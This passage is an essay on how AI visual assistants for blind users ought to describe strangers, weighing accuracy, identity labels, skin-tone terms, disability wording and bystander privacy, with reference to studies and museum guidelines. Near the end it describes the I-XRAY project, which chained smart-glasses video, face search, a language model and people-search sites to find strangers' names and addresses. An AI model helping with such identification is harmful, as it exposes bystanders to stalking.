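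This finding shows a weakness in using sight as the standard. *Cripping AI*, a 2026 paper by disability scholars, criticises systems that assume there is one objective description every blind person should receive. It points out that developers usually train these systems on descriptions by sighted crowdworkers, and that the results often miss what blind people need or take sighted knowledge for granted. "Three steps ahead, slightly to your left" might be the most valuable thing the assistant could tell a blind traveller, even though a sighted traveller who glances along the platform has no use for it. Defenders of the equality argument can accept this and keep most of their position if they treat a sighted person's glance as a guide to what should be available and let the user decide what to hear and in what form.

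The Maryland study offers some support for that reading. One participant, a lawyer, discovered that the app had left out parts of an image as "inappropriate". He wanted it to describe everything visible "as objectively and neutrally as possible", and he began breaking his questions into small pieces so that the app had less opportunity to filter the answers. But the study provides little evidence about strangers, because participants were alone for about two thirds of the interactions and only 11% took place among strangers.

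That share may rise as systems move from single photographs to live video. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT's live video and found that it handled still scenes well but changing ones poorly. Google still launched a live video tool, Guided Vision, for its Gemini assistant on 1 October 2026. It describes the surroundings in real time, answers follow-up questions and tells users which way to move the camera (Keverenge, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, 2026).

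Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, describe Karen Morad, a 16-year-old from Cairo who went blind five years ago. On safari in Kenya, she used her brother's app, ScribeMe, through a pair of Meta glasses. It gave her a running commentary on the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing, and she said afterwards that she "could truly see". Thousands of people in 140 countries now use the app. On a railway platform, the same kind of commentary would include every passenger who walked past, whether or not the wearer had asked about them.

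### Mistakes the listener cannot see

The main objection is that blind users can't easily catch the assistant's errors. A sighted person who misjudges a stranger at a glance can look again, but a blind person has only the assistant's description, which sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. Be My AI's first testers told OpenAI that it made basic mistakes with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", and it told one of them about an item that was not on the menu.

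Some mistakes are obvious to blind users. In *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024), a reviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) reports that GPT-4 almost always mistook his guide dog's harness for a purse or some other leather object. In a 2026 AFB survey, quoted in SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), a participant asked an AI tool how to use a tube of ointment and was told to take four chewable tablets twice a day. The participant has since decided to check such things with a human.

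Blind users rarely have anything to check a description of a stranger against. AFB's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a caption that reports people smiling at a party when the picture shows three people in suits at a funeral. A blind person who accepted that caption might send a cheerful reply. People can find errors hard to dismiss even in descriptions of their own faces. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* mentions a blind man whose AI description did not match what he knew of his hair colour and expressions. He said that this could make a person feel insecure.

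Two studies give a rough idea of how often these tools make errors and how often blind users miss them. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app answered incorrectly 22.2% of the time and declined to answer 10.8% of the time, yet participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which blind participants used an object recogniser on cans, bottles and bags of crisps. They caught only half of its errors, even after several attempts.

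If people caught errors at the same rate in both settings, the share of answers that were wrong and went unnoticed would be

0.222 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11,

or about one in nine. This is only an illustration, because the studies involved different tools and tasks. Newer models than GPT-4o should make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, a person can feel and shake a can of soup, which is not an option with a fellow passenger, so the share of errors caught would probably be lower for descriptions of people.

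The same difficulty affects the research, where high satisfaction is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues counted an interaction as successful when the participant said it was, and most did. But some had accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing-machine dials because they had no practical way to check them. In the laboratory, eight participants told the app that its answer was helpful or great, including some who had not found it helpful enough.

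An assistant's hedges may not show where it is wrong, which weakens the common reply that it should say when it is unsure. In the AFB reviewer's living room, the model wrote cautiously that a wooden wall decoration "resembles a map or continent outline", and the carving did show the state of West Virginia. It stated flatly that a rack held a white towel and a red storage box, but both were blankets. One room is little evidence, but a listener who trusted the plain statements and doubted the hedged one would have been wrong each time. Facebook's testers had also found spoken confidence levels ominous.

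A more promising method, used in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), is to generate several descriptions of the same picture and show the user where they differ. Suppose a model gets some detail wrong 20% of the time. If its errors were independent, three descriptions would all be wrong only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. But errors about people often share a cause. A model that has learned to associate white coats with doctors will call a pharmacist a doctor in all three, and the agreement will make the mistake more convincing.

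Follow-up questions have a similar limit. When the app told one of the Maryland participants that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90, he asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app corrected itself. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had checked the picture again or merely agreed with him. A traveller who asks "Is that really a man?" may also get mere agreement. "What makes you think so?" is a better question, because an answer such as "a beard" gives the traveller some evidence to judge.

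A human volunteer is the best check available on an AI's description. Be My Eyes lets users call one at any point in a conversation with Be My AI, and the volunteer can look again, ask the user to move the camera, and notice that an event the AI called a party is a funeral. But the call takes time, and people on a station platform may move before a volunteer answers. It also lets another person see the picture, which matters to anyone who turned to AI for privacy. And a volunteer can't see a stranger's gender or ethnicity any better than other sighted people can, so calling one is a better remedy for a misread sign than for a mistaken identity label.

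Defenders' stronger answer is that leaving details out can also mislead. The lawyer in the Maryland study noticed that the app was omitting things, but many users would not. Someone who hears "two adults and a child" cannot know that the assistant also detected a wheelchair, a beard and wet eyes. Such an omission is as hard to check as an error, and the user did not choose it. On this view, blind adults who know that the assistant makes mistakes should decide for themselves how much risk to accept, as they do when they ask a passer-by for directions.

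The argument that blind users should decide for themselves whether to risk errors is persuasive when a mistake affects only them, as when the assistant misreads a menu. But when it gets a stranger's gender wrong, the stranger shares the embarrassment without having accepted any risk. Severity also matters. OpenAI reports that Be My Eyes warns its users not to rely on the feature for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street, and a mistake about somebody's coat is less serious. The risk of error justifies caution about labels and moods, where errors are likely and affect other people. It gives much less reason to leave out hair, clothing or a wheelchair, which a model can usually get right and which the user may need to know about at once.

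### The platform under this position

Asked who is nearby, an assistant that follows this position might answer:

> "There are three people near you. One uses a powered wheelchair and has dark brown skin, short grey hair and a hospital lanyard. Another, probably a man, has light skin and a beard and is wearing a skirt. His eyes are wet and he may have been crying. The third is a child in a headscarf and a school uniform."

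The traveller could now tell the two adults apart. They might ask A about the next train and leave B alone, and they would know to speak towards someone seated.

Not every defender would word the description this way. Some want only the visible details and would cut "probably a man" and "may have been crying", leaving the traveller to draw conclusions from the beard, the skirt and the wet eyes. Others want the full first impression and would keep both phrases. Given the Maryland study, an assistant might also do better to start with a dozen words and let the traveller ask for the rest.

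The sources also disagree about whether to read out the name on A's lanyard. Participants in the interviews by Stangl and colleagues wanted to hear any text in an image, for all seven kinds of source, and a sighted passenger standing close enough could read the name. Be My Eyes' rule against identifying people suggests leaving it out. The crest on C's uniform raises the same problem but is more worrying, since a listener could learn from it where to find a child on a weekday afternoon. Any sighted adult on the platform can see the crest, so the equality argument by itself gives no reason to leave it out.

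## The case for visible features in place of identity labels

An assistant can describe a person's skin tone, hair, clothing and aids such as a wheelchair or white cane, and use an identity label only when the person has stated it or the user already knows it. This tells the user more than "a person" would, without passing on a sighted onlooker's guesses about identity. Bahram advises museums to give skin colour but not ethnicity, which applies the same rule to a single trait.

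The American Anthropological Association's *Guidelines for Creating Image Descriptions* (2019) describe one portrait twice. A describer who knows how the sitter identifies writes "Nell, a white woman with short black hair". One who doesn't know writes "a light-skinned person" and uses "they". Both versions describe the glasses, patterned shirt and bow tie in the same way.

Supporters of describing visible features argue that a picture can't confirm an identity label. A viewer can check a portrait to see whether the person wears glasses, but not whether the person is a woman. Hanley and colleagues also argue that describing visible features respects autonomy, because it leaves the people in the picture free to choose their own labels and lets blind listeners draw their own conclusions privately, as sighted people do.

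### What people who are often misdescribed prefer

The best evidence for this position comes from people who depend on descriptions and suffer from bad ones. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 adults who used screen readers for most of their computing, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three belonged to both groups. Fourteen were totally blind, and ten had a disability besides blindness.

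Nineteen participants knew that other people had misrepresented them, usually by getting their race or gender wrong. This had seriously hurt nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants, but only four of the 17 people of colour. Blind people made these mistakes too. Sophie, who is Indian, said people in blind communities regularly assumed she was white because of how she talked.

Participants said little about identity when they described themselves. Of the 22 who posted photos at least monthly, 21 wrote descriptions. Twenty of them regularly mentioned what they were doing, 20 mentioned clothing, and 17 mentioned canes, guide dogs or similar aids. Only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities, though not every time. Most assumed their friends already knew what they looked like. Sixteen of the other 19 said they would consider describing their appearance if they were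 talking about their identity, and 11 said they would consider it if the picture were public.

The participants wanted to know much more about other people than they volunteered about themselves. Nineteen considered appearance especially important when a conversation was about identity. About a dozen wanted to know who appeared in the media, and about as many wanted to "read a room" and find people like themselves. A Black deafblind man, whom the researchers call Blue, argued online with an activist without knowing she was a woman, and she accused him of talking to her as men typically talk to women. Sophie learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague complained about being paid less than a man, and she regretted missing the conversations they might have had earlier.

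The participants largely agreed that a describer who can ask the person, or consult their public profile, should use the person's own words. When the describer can't find out what those are, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete visual details to identity labels.

Despite that agreement, participants raised several objections. A few transgender and non-binary participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, because hearing it affirmed them. Two participants thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they had made about someone's identity, since not doing so withheld information from blind people. Others worried that constantly mentioning appearance would give it more weight than it has for a sighted person glancing at a picture, or would pressure minorities to disclose more than they wished.

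They were much more divided about letting AI describe people. Six wanted companies to release AI descriptions of appearance despite the risk of bias, nine wanted them to wait, and ten doubted that the technology was appropriate at all. Creo, a non-binary participant, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI on pictures of themselves, and it sometimes described them as a happy 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a happy 50-year-old man. Twenty-four participants also said that people must be able to control how AI describes them and to opt out. A social network could offer that through its profiles, but bystanders on a railway platform cannot tell a stranger's phone how to describe them.

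Bennett and colleagues recruited through leaders of activist groups, so their participants had probably thought about these questions more than most blind people have. The participants' near-unanimity on wording is still striking, because they disagreed about so much else. It supports describing visible features instead of using identity labels, if an assistant is going to describe strangers. However, the researchers cautioned against letting AI describe people's appearance at all, and preferred software that helps human describers.

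### Two museums' rules compared

Museums were writing rules like these before vision-language models existed. The table compares *Guidelines for Image Description* from Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York, with the rules of the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) Chicago, which Hanley and colleagues reproduce.

| Trait | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | One of five terms from "light" to "dark" when clearly visible | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible |
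| Race and ethnicity | "Black" or "white" where skin tone is obvious; ethnicity where known and verified | "Black", "Latino", "Asian" and so on where "obvious and known" |
| Gender | "Person" and "they" unless gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | "Person" unless gender matters to the content and is "clearly evident and verifiable" |
| Age | Terms from "baby" to "older person" | Nearly the same terms |
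| Disability | Describe physical disabilities | No rule |

The difference between "and/or" and "and" in the gender rules matters because MCA Chicago requires some way of checking a person's gender, whereas Cooper Hewitt accepts a sufficiently clear performance. One of Cooper Hewitt's examples describes a drawing of a man and a woman in a convertible. The woman wears a bikini and smiles flirtatiously, and the museum explains that both figures' gender is clearly performed and important to the picture. It describes two visitors playing with an exhibit in a photograph as "two people" because nobody knows how they identify. But another example calls a saxophonist in a pinstripe suit "a medium-dark skinned man" without explaining how the writer knew his gender. A model trained to follow such examples would learn that a suit and tie are enough to call someone a man.

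Cooper Hewitt allows "black" and "white" wherever skin tone is obvious, which treats racial labels as precise words for colour. But Marvelette, a Latina participant in the interviews by Bennett and colleagues, said that skin tone and racial identity "don't always equate". Yorkville University's *Describing People for Alt Text* also mixes the two. Under the title "Visual Details Over Identity", it labels a stock photograph with "short gray hair", "red lipstick" and "white skin". A listener could hear "white skin" as either a colour or a race.

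Neither museum worries much about age, although age can be as hard to judge as gender. The two lists make mistakes less likely by using broad age bands. "Adult" is a safer guess than "in her forties", and it is usually enough for a listener to know how to address someone.

### Naming a skin tone

Cooper Hewitt borrows its five skin-tone terms from emoji: light, medium-light, medium, medium-dark and dark. The emoji shades come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick developed in the 1970s to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, and the emoji set merges the two lightest. The sociologist Ellis Monk later designed a ten-shade scale to cover a wider range of skin tones, and Google released it in 2022.

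Such scales let a developer sort photographs by shade and check whether an assistant detects a smile or a cane as reliably at one end as at the other. They also place everyone on the same range, which ordinary descriptions often fail to do.

Skin-shade scales do not measure race. Two people of the same shade may belong to different racial groups, and siblings may differ in shade. The camera adds errors, since dim light makes every face look darker and a flash makes it look lighter. These errors are more visible on a finer scale, because a small change in lighting is more likely to change someone's category when there are ten shades than when there are only "light" and "dark".

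Ten shades are also harder to use in speech than on a colour chart, because "shade seven" means nothing to a listener who has not learned the chart. Hoang, a participant in *It's Complicated*, said that even "medium skin tone" was ambiguous and asked what it would mean to someone with no perception of colour. Marvelette, speaking to blind audiences, preferred "caramel, Brown skin". Others objected that sorting people into light and dark feeds colourism, which is prejudice in favour of lighter skin.

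Descriptions of skin tone are also less purely visual than the museums' rules imply. Cooper Hewitt describes Michelle Obama's official portrait as showing "her medium-dark skin rendered in grayscale". The painter made her skin grey, so the describer must have written "medium-dark" because they knew what Obama looks like.

An assistant should probably use plain words such as "dark brown skin" rather than a position on a skin-tone scale, provided it describes light skin just as plainly.

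### What a beard gives away

Critics say that leaving out a label achieves little if the listener can work it out. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose that half of people are men and half are women, and that 40% of the men and 0.5% of the women have beards. Then, by Bayes' rule,

P(man | beard) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.2 / 0.2025 ≈ 0.99.

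A group of 10,000 people would include 2,000 bearded men and 25 bearded women. A listener who hears "a person with a beard" can therefore infer with about 99% probability that the person is a man, so the wording doesn't keep gender private, at least when the feature described is a beard.

Omitting the label still makes descriptions more accurate. In the example, "a person with a beard" is true of all 2,025 people, while "a man" is false of 25. In a million descriptions of bearded people, the label would be false about 12,000 times. Most listeners would assume that the person is a man anyway, so omitting the label moves many of these errors from the assistant to the listener. But a listener who knows that the only evidence was a beard can easily change their mind on hearing the person's name or voice. Someone who has heard "a man" may suppose that the assistant had better evidence.

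The calculation also leaves out people who are neither men nor women, as the older gender classifiers did. The omission matters most for a non-binary person with a beard, because either label would be wrong.

Other features reveal much less about gender. If 10% of men and 5% of women had short grey hair, a stranger described that way would have only a two-thirds chance of being a man. Visible features therefore reveal gender almost completely for some strangers and hardly at all for others, so developers can't promise that describing them will either hide or convey gender.

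One feature can also change what a listener infers from another, as with person B on the platform. Suppose one in 500 of the bearded men and one in five of the bearded women wear a skirt. That leaves four men and five women, so the probability that a person with a beard and a skirt is a man falls to 4/9, or about 44%. A traveller who heard only about the beard would be nearly certain that person B was a man, and mentioning the skirt too would remove that certainty. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a guitar, which may change what a listener infers from "person" and "long hair".

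Whoever selects the features therefore still influences the conclusion. Hanley and colleagues add that sighted people rely on many subtle cues they could not list, whereas software reports a few crude ones. They also doubt that features and categories are fully separate, since people notice skin tone or eye shape partly because their society uses these features to sort people. This is a fair criticism of any claim that visible features are neutral, but features still differ from labels, because an assistant can describe a person's beard correctly even when it would mislabel the person.

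### When plain description turns into euphemism

A listener may also fail to work out what a description implies. *Describing Diversity* (Hutchinson, Thompson and Cock, 2020) examines how British theatres describe characters to blind audiences. The researchers surveyed 71 blind or visually impaired people, 68 theatre workers and 80 audio describers. They also interviewed 22 people and held workshops with about 40 describers and staff from VocalEyes, an organisation that provides audio description. According to Royal Holloway, the report later influenced the broadcaster ITV's policy.

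One blind theatregoer recalled a description that focused on a character's outfits. The listener gathered from these that the character was trans, "but maybe not!" Some describers admitted avoiding certain characteristics for fear of getting them wrong. One said that euphemisms about fatness could be more offensive than plain words.

The report recommends naming an actor's ethnicity, disability or gender where the describer can learn it, preferably from the actor. It argues that describers see Blackness and Whiteness, "not simply shades and textures of hair and skin", and that avoiding the words can erase the people on stage. This is a serious challenge to describing only what is visible, but it is compatible with the middle position, which allows known labels. VocalEyes has tried a questionnaire that asks actors how they wish to be identified. A theatre can send one to its cast days before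 the show, whereas the traveller's assistant has only a few seconds and nobody to ask.

A useful check is whether the assistant would mention a feature even if it were free to use the label. B's skirt passes because it helps the traveller recognise B. If the assistant looked for a strong jaw or an Adam's apple and reported those, it would be stating a gender indirectly, and saying "a man" would be more honest.

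### "Appears to be" and "presents as"

The two common hedges keep the label while admitting doubt, but they mean different things. "Appears to be a woman" reports an onlooker's impression. "Presents as a woman" implies that the person intends to be seen as a woman, which a photograph can't show. When said of a trans woman, it can also suggest that she isn't really a woman.

The MRCT Center's *Accessibility 101* (2024), a set of answers from a webinar on making clinical research accessible, recommends "a person" and "they" for someone who may appear to be a woman but not identify as one. This wording avoids both the label "woman" and a hedge such as "appears to be".

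"Appears" is more useful for details that a better photograph could confirm than for a stranger's gender or ethnicity, which no number of photographs can confirm. In "The person appears to be holding a cane," the word indicates that the object is blurred or partly hidden, and another photograph may show it clearly.

Hedges can also single people out. If the assistant calls A "a woman" and B "someone who appears to be a man", the traveller will suspect that something about B is unusual. Hedging about everyone would remove the contrast, but it would lengthen every answer, and the listener would soon learn nothing from the hedges.

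Stating the evidence usually works better. If the traveller asks whether B is a man, the assistant can say that it can't tell from the picture, and that B has a beard and is wearing a skirt. The two participants who wanted describers to share their assumptions would probably want it to add that many people would take B for a man. That wording at least makes clear whose judgement it is, but it goes further than most of the other participants wanted.

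### Mentioning a trait for everyone

An accurate description of visible features can still be unfair if the assistant mentions a feature only for some people. Hutchinson and colleagues found this pattern in 26 of VocalEyes' audio introductions, which describe a play's set and characters before the performance. The introductions never mentioned skin colour when every character was white, but one described "an all-Black cast". With mixed casts, describers almost always conveyed that a character was Black, but mentioned whiteness mainly when a white character stood beside a Black one or the play was about race. They also used a much wider vocabulary for white skin than for Black skin and hair.

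They recommend naming whiteness as well as Blackness. If the whole cast is white, the describer should say so once at the start. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* explains why by quoting the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson, who asks what readers picture when a description says only "a person". Many will assume the person is white, and mentioning skin tone only when it is dark confirms that assumption.

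Even careful writers can treat white skin as the default. An example in Cooper Hewitt's guidelines describes a playground where "four small blonde children" face "a child with darker skin", so readers have to infer the four children's skin tone from their hair. Bennett and colleagues suggest "a person with darker skin" as a replacement for a label that the describer can't confirm. When that person is alone, "darker" implies a comparison with an unmentioned white person, which "dark skin" avoids.

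The equal-mention rule is harder to apply to a wheelchair or a headscarf than to skin tone, because everyone has a skin tone but most people in a picture don't have a wheelchair or a headscarf. Calling the others "non-disabled" would be another guess, since many disabilities are invisible. It is better for the assistant to describe how each person is sitting or standing and what they are wearing, so that it mentions the wheelchair and headscarf as ordinary details.

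### Describing disability

Describing visible features works particularly well when a stranger uses an aid such as a wheelchair, cane or guide dog. Cooper Hewitt tells describers to include physical disabilities, but Hanley and colleagues observe that its examples mention a wheelchair and never call anyone "disabled". Naming the aid avoids choosing a label for the stranger, which is difficult even with good intentions. Some people prefer "disabled person" because disability is part of who they are, and others prefer "person with a disability" because it puts the person first. Taylor, a participant in the 2021 interviews, was proud of being blind and autistic but said their chronic illnesses were "definitely not a point of pride".

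A single word can add a judgment to a factual description. Hutchinson and colleagues quote an introduction's description of one character: "though his hands move very efficiently as he operates a Braille machine". The word "though" implies that his competence is surprising. An assistant should say that someone uses a powered wheelchair, not that they are confined to one or get about despite it.

Theatre people disagreed about whether to mention an actor's wheelchair when it has nothing to do with the part. Many feared that mentioning it would draw attention to casting that was meant to be unremarkable. But a wheelchair makes noise on stage, which may confuse listeners if no one explains it. On a platform, the traveller may likewise hear the motor of A's chair.

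This approach can't represent a disability that has no visible sign. Hannah Thompson of Royal Holloway, who co-wrote the report, led a later project, *Inclusive Description for Equality and Access (IDEA)*, to help theatres apply the findings. Its partners included Mind the Gap, a theatre company that works with learning-disabled actors. Unless those actors say how they identify, a description limited to visible features will omit their disability. That omission is a loss for a theatre that wants its audience to know who is on stage, but privacy usually requires it when the person described is a stranger on a platform.

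### Who decides what is relevant

An assistant can't mention everything it sees, so most guidance recommends including what is relevant. The University of Arizona Health Sciences' *Alt text* says age and skin colour are unnecessary unless they matter to the story. Its example is a healthy-ageing event, where the description should include "older men and women". The describers in the VocalEyes workshops proposed that a detail is relevant if the outcome would be different without it.

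Critics find this test arbitrary. A theatre professional asked who has the power to decide what is relevant, and survey respondents did disagree about relevance. Theatre professionals were less likely than blind respondents or describers to think that casting decisions made a characteristic relevant. Hutchinson and colleagues advise describers who are in doubt that "something will almost always be relevant to someone in the audience". An assistant that followed this as a rule could justify mentioning almost anything. MCA Chicago's *Reading Images a New Layer* reports that when several volunteers described the same image, the differences between their descriptions showed how subjective the task was.

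An assistant has an advantage over these describers because it is usually answering a question from the listener. If the traveller asks who could help with a heavy bag, it matters that one of the three people is a child, but nobody's skin tone matters if the question is which passenger is wearing a red coat. The assistant still has to judge what is relevant, but the traveller can ask for more, which an audience listening to a recording can't do. The argument is weaker for open questions such as "Who is nearby?", where the assistant has to guess why the traveller is asking.

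Visible features also take longer to say. "A Black woman" is three words, and "a person with dark brown skin, long braided hair and a yellow dress" is 13. For five people, that is 15 words against 65. The comparison is not quite fair, because the longer version includes hair and clothing that help the traveller find each person. But the *Guide for Writing Image Captions*, which adopts MCA Chicago's rules on gender and age, allows only 30 words for a whole image, and blind users of Be My AI have complained about long answers. Equal mention makes the problem worse, because if the assistant adds a trait for one person, it has to add it for the rest.

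The assistant can keep a description short by choosing features that distinguish the people in the image. Fryer (2023), in *Erasure or over-exposure?*, argues that listeners need to tell people apart, and that describers tend to help them by relying on sensitive markers such as race, age and body shape. Less sensitive details, a beard and short grey hair, distinguish the two adults on the platform, so the first answer does not need to mention anyone's skin tone.

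### The platform under this position

Asked who is nearby, an assistant that follows this position might answer:

> "There are three people near you. One adult has short grey hair and uses a powered wheelchair. Another adult has a beard and is wearing a skirt. The third person is a child in a school uniform and a headscarf."

If the traveller then asked what the adults looked like, the assistant would say that the first has dark brown skin and the second has light skin. Some defenders would include skin tone from the start because any sighted person can see it, and they would then have to include the child's too. If the assistant mentioned B's eyes, it would call them wet without saying whether B was crying.

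The traveller can tell the adults apart and knows that one is seated. The description helps less if the traveller would rather approach a woman, because the beard and skirt don't establish B's gender and short grey hair is almost no indication of A's. Many listeners will infer a religion from the headscarf even though the assistant doesn't name one.

The museum rules conflict over the lanyard. Cooper Hewitt tells describers to transcribe all the text in an image, but also says it may be inappropriate to identify someone who is not a public figure. A's name is both visible text and an identification. The crest on C's uniform is also a visible feature, and a rule that separates features from labels does not settle whether to mention it.

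## The case for putting the person in the picture first

The school crest is hard for all three earlier positions because each is mainly about what makes a description accurate or useful. People who put the bystander first start with the child on the platform, who never agreed to let anyone capture, describe, store or search for them, will probably never hear the description, and can't correct it if it is wrong. On this view, an assistant needs a reason to pass on each detail about a stranger, and it isn't enough that anyone could see it.

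Some of these complaints are more serious than others. A description that isn't kept after the traveller hears it does person B little harm, but a stored picture can reach people B has never met, and a face search can use it to find B's name and address. Requiring consent for everything would not work, because a blind traveller can't ask everyone on a platform for permission before finding out who is there. A workable version of the position therefore limits what can be done to people who haven't been asked for consent.

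### Privacy in a public place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why people can have privacy claims even in public. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, she argued that privacy does not depend on keeping information secret. It depends on whether information moves in the way people expect in the setting where it arose. To describe any such movement, one has to specify five things:

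- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information
- the terms of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "only with consent".

A patient expects a doctor to discuss the patient's illness with a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer the same information, the doctor breaks the patient's trust, even though only the recipient has changed.

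The claim that anything visible in public may be described is based only on the type of information, but other factors also matter. The table compares three ways person B's appearance might reach someone.

| | A glance | A spoken description | A stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | B, by being there | The traveller's phone and the assistant | Whoever holds the file |
| Recipient | Other people on the platform | The traveller and the company that runs the assistant | Anyone with access, now or later |
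| Subject | B | B | B |
| Type of information | A rough impression | Details the assistant selects | An exact image or text, perhaps with time and place |
| Terms | B can see who is looking, and the onlooker soon forgets | B can't tell what the assistant said, but it need last only seconds | The holder can copy, search and combine it for years |

A spoken description is much closer to a glance than to a stored record. It also resembles a sighted companion quietly telling a blind friend who is around, which people already accept. The main differences are that a company receives the picture and that B cannot see anyone looking. The first difference becomes small if the company deletes the picture at once. Nissenbaum's test therefore gives little support to a ban on describing strangers, but strong support to a ban on keeping the results or searching with them.

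Putting the person in the picture first also limits how much an assistant should say. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "civil inattention" for the way strangers in public notice each other briefly and then look away. A sighted passenger may notice that a stranger's eyes are wet, but it would be rude to stare and study the stranger's face. A description that lists everything visible is more like staring than glancing.

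One objection is that judging new practices by existing expectations favours the people those expectations already suit. Sighted people developed the customs of looking, and blind people had little say in them. Nissenbaum allows for this by treating a break with custom as a warning, then asking whether the new practice serves the setting's purposes and people's interests better than the old one. Helping a blind passenger find assistance is a good reason to change a custom, but it does not justify keeping B's picture for a year, because the passenger doesn't need it after the train has left.

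### What bystanders and blind people accept

People's reactions to head-worn cameras depend partly on who is wearing them. Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 31 people in cafés for *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), after someone nearby had worn such a device. Most were indifferent or negative.

For *The AT Effect* (2016), Halley Profita and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people about someone using a head-mounted display in public, and varied what respondents learned about the wearer's disability. Respondents found it more acceptable when the device was helping a disabled person. This is good evidence that the purpose matters, but respondents were judging a scenario, and people who accept a stranger wearing the device may not agree to have it describe them.

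For *Up to a Limit?* (2018), Tousif Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 62 sighted people and then conducted nine interviews. Participants were more willing to share some kinds of personal information with visually impaired people than with other people. They would share more if they had better control over where the information went, which they would not have on a railway platform.

Blind people have reservations too. For *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders with Camera-Based Assistive Technologies* (2022), Taslima Akter and colleagues surveyed 128 visually impaired and 136 sighted people about glasses that describe those nearby. The visually impaired participants thought it fair to receive information from all directions, including behind them, where a sighted person would not see. But some were uncomfortable hearing a bystander's weight or gender, which they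 considered impolite or improper. Both groups worried that the AI would misrepresent people.

Blind people interviewed by Stangl and colleagues often wanted to know a person's gender, but they were talking about published pictures, not people standing nearby. If Nissenbaum is right, the same detail can be welcome in one setting and improper in the other.

Newer research on camera glasses suggests that wearers feel responsible for bystanders but have few ways to protect them. *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Divyanshu Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 people who kept diaries about wearing such glasses and were then interviewed. They thought the recording lights were ineffective, partly because the glasses look ordinary to anyone who doesn't recognise them, and they found looking after other people's privacy an emotional burden. The sample is small, and the study was not about blind wearers,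 who would also find it harder to notice when someone nearby was uncomfortable.

The studies support an exception for assistive use, but bystanders can only make allowances for a disability they know about. A blind wearer may therefore have to disclose a sensitive trait to gain strangers' trust.

### From a student project to NameTag

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how easily someone could add face search to ordinary smart glasses. Their project, I-XRAY, streamed video from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Instagram. A program detected faces in the stream and sent them to PimEyes, a public search engine that finds other pictures of the same face. A language model then inferred a likely name from the web pages where those pictures appeared. People-search sites could then supply a home address and phone number for that name. The students tried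 the system on strangers but did not release the code.

The language model in this chain didn't have to recognise a face because PimEyes did the matching. An assistant that refuses to name people from their faces could still help with such a search if another program gave it the web pages.

Meta, which makes the glasses, had been considering face recognition of its own since at least 2021. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the Meta AI app, which people use with the glasses, contained code for an inactive feature called NameTag. Dellinger (2026), in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*, writes that the system was reportedly designed to recognise people seen through the glasses and tell the wearer who they were, and that people had downloaded the app to more than 50 million devices. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may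 be further along than you realize*, writes that the core components had been in the app since January.

NameTag stored unrecognised faces on the phone, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* adds that NameTag could later notify the wearer when it recognised a face it had captured before. Matching faces this way is enough to help someone follow a person around, even if the system cannot name that person.

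Meta removed the code on 5 June. Andy Stone, its head of communications, called WIRED's report "shoddy" and complained that readers had to reach the fourth paragraph to learn that the feature was not enabled. He also said the company had made no final decision about the feature. Meta denied that the report had prompted the removal. In *VICTORY*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public outcry.

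Stone's complaint has some merit. Engadget reported that a security researcher who reviewed the code found that no part of NameTag was running or sending biometric data to Meta. The episode is evidence of what Meta had built and was considering, but it doesn't show that the system ever identified a bystander. It does show that a company can prepare such a feature on millions of phones through routine updates, without giving the people it would recognise any chance to object.

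### The backlash and its cost to disabled wearers

Covert filming had already made the glasses unpopular. Horne mentions people who modified them to disable the recording light. By July, Instagram was banning users who harassed and recorded people with the glasses (Bonk, 2026, *Instagram is now banning users who make creepy content with Meta glasses*). In August, *Meta glasses face more challenges* (Hutchinson, 2026) described bans, restrictions and a new market for apps that alert people to nearby camera devices.

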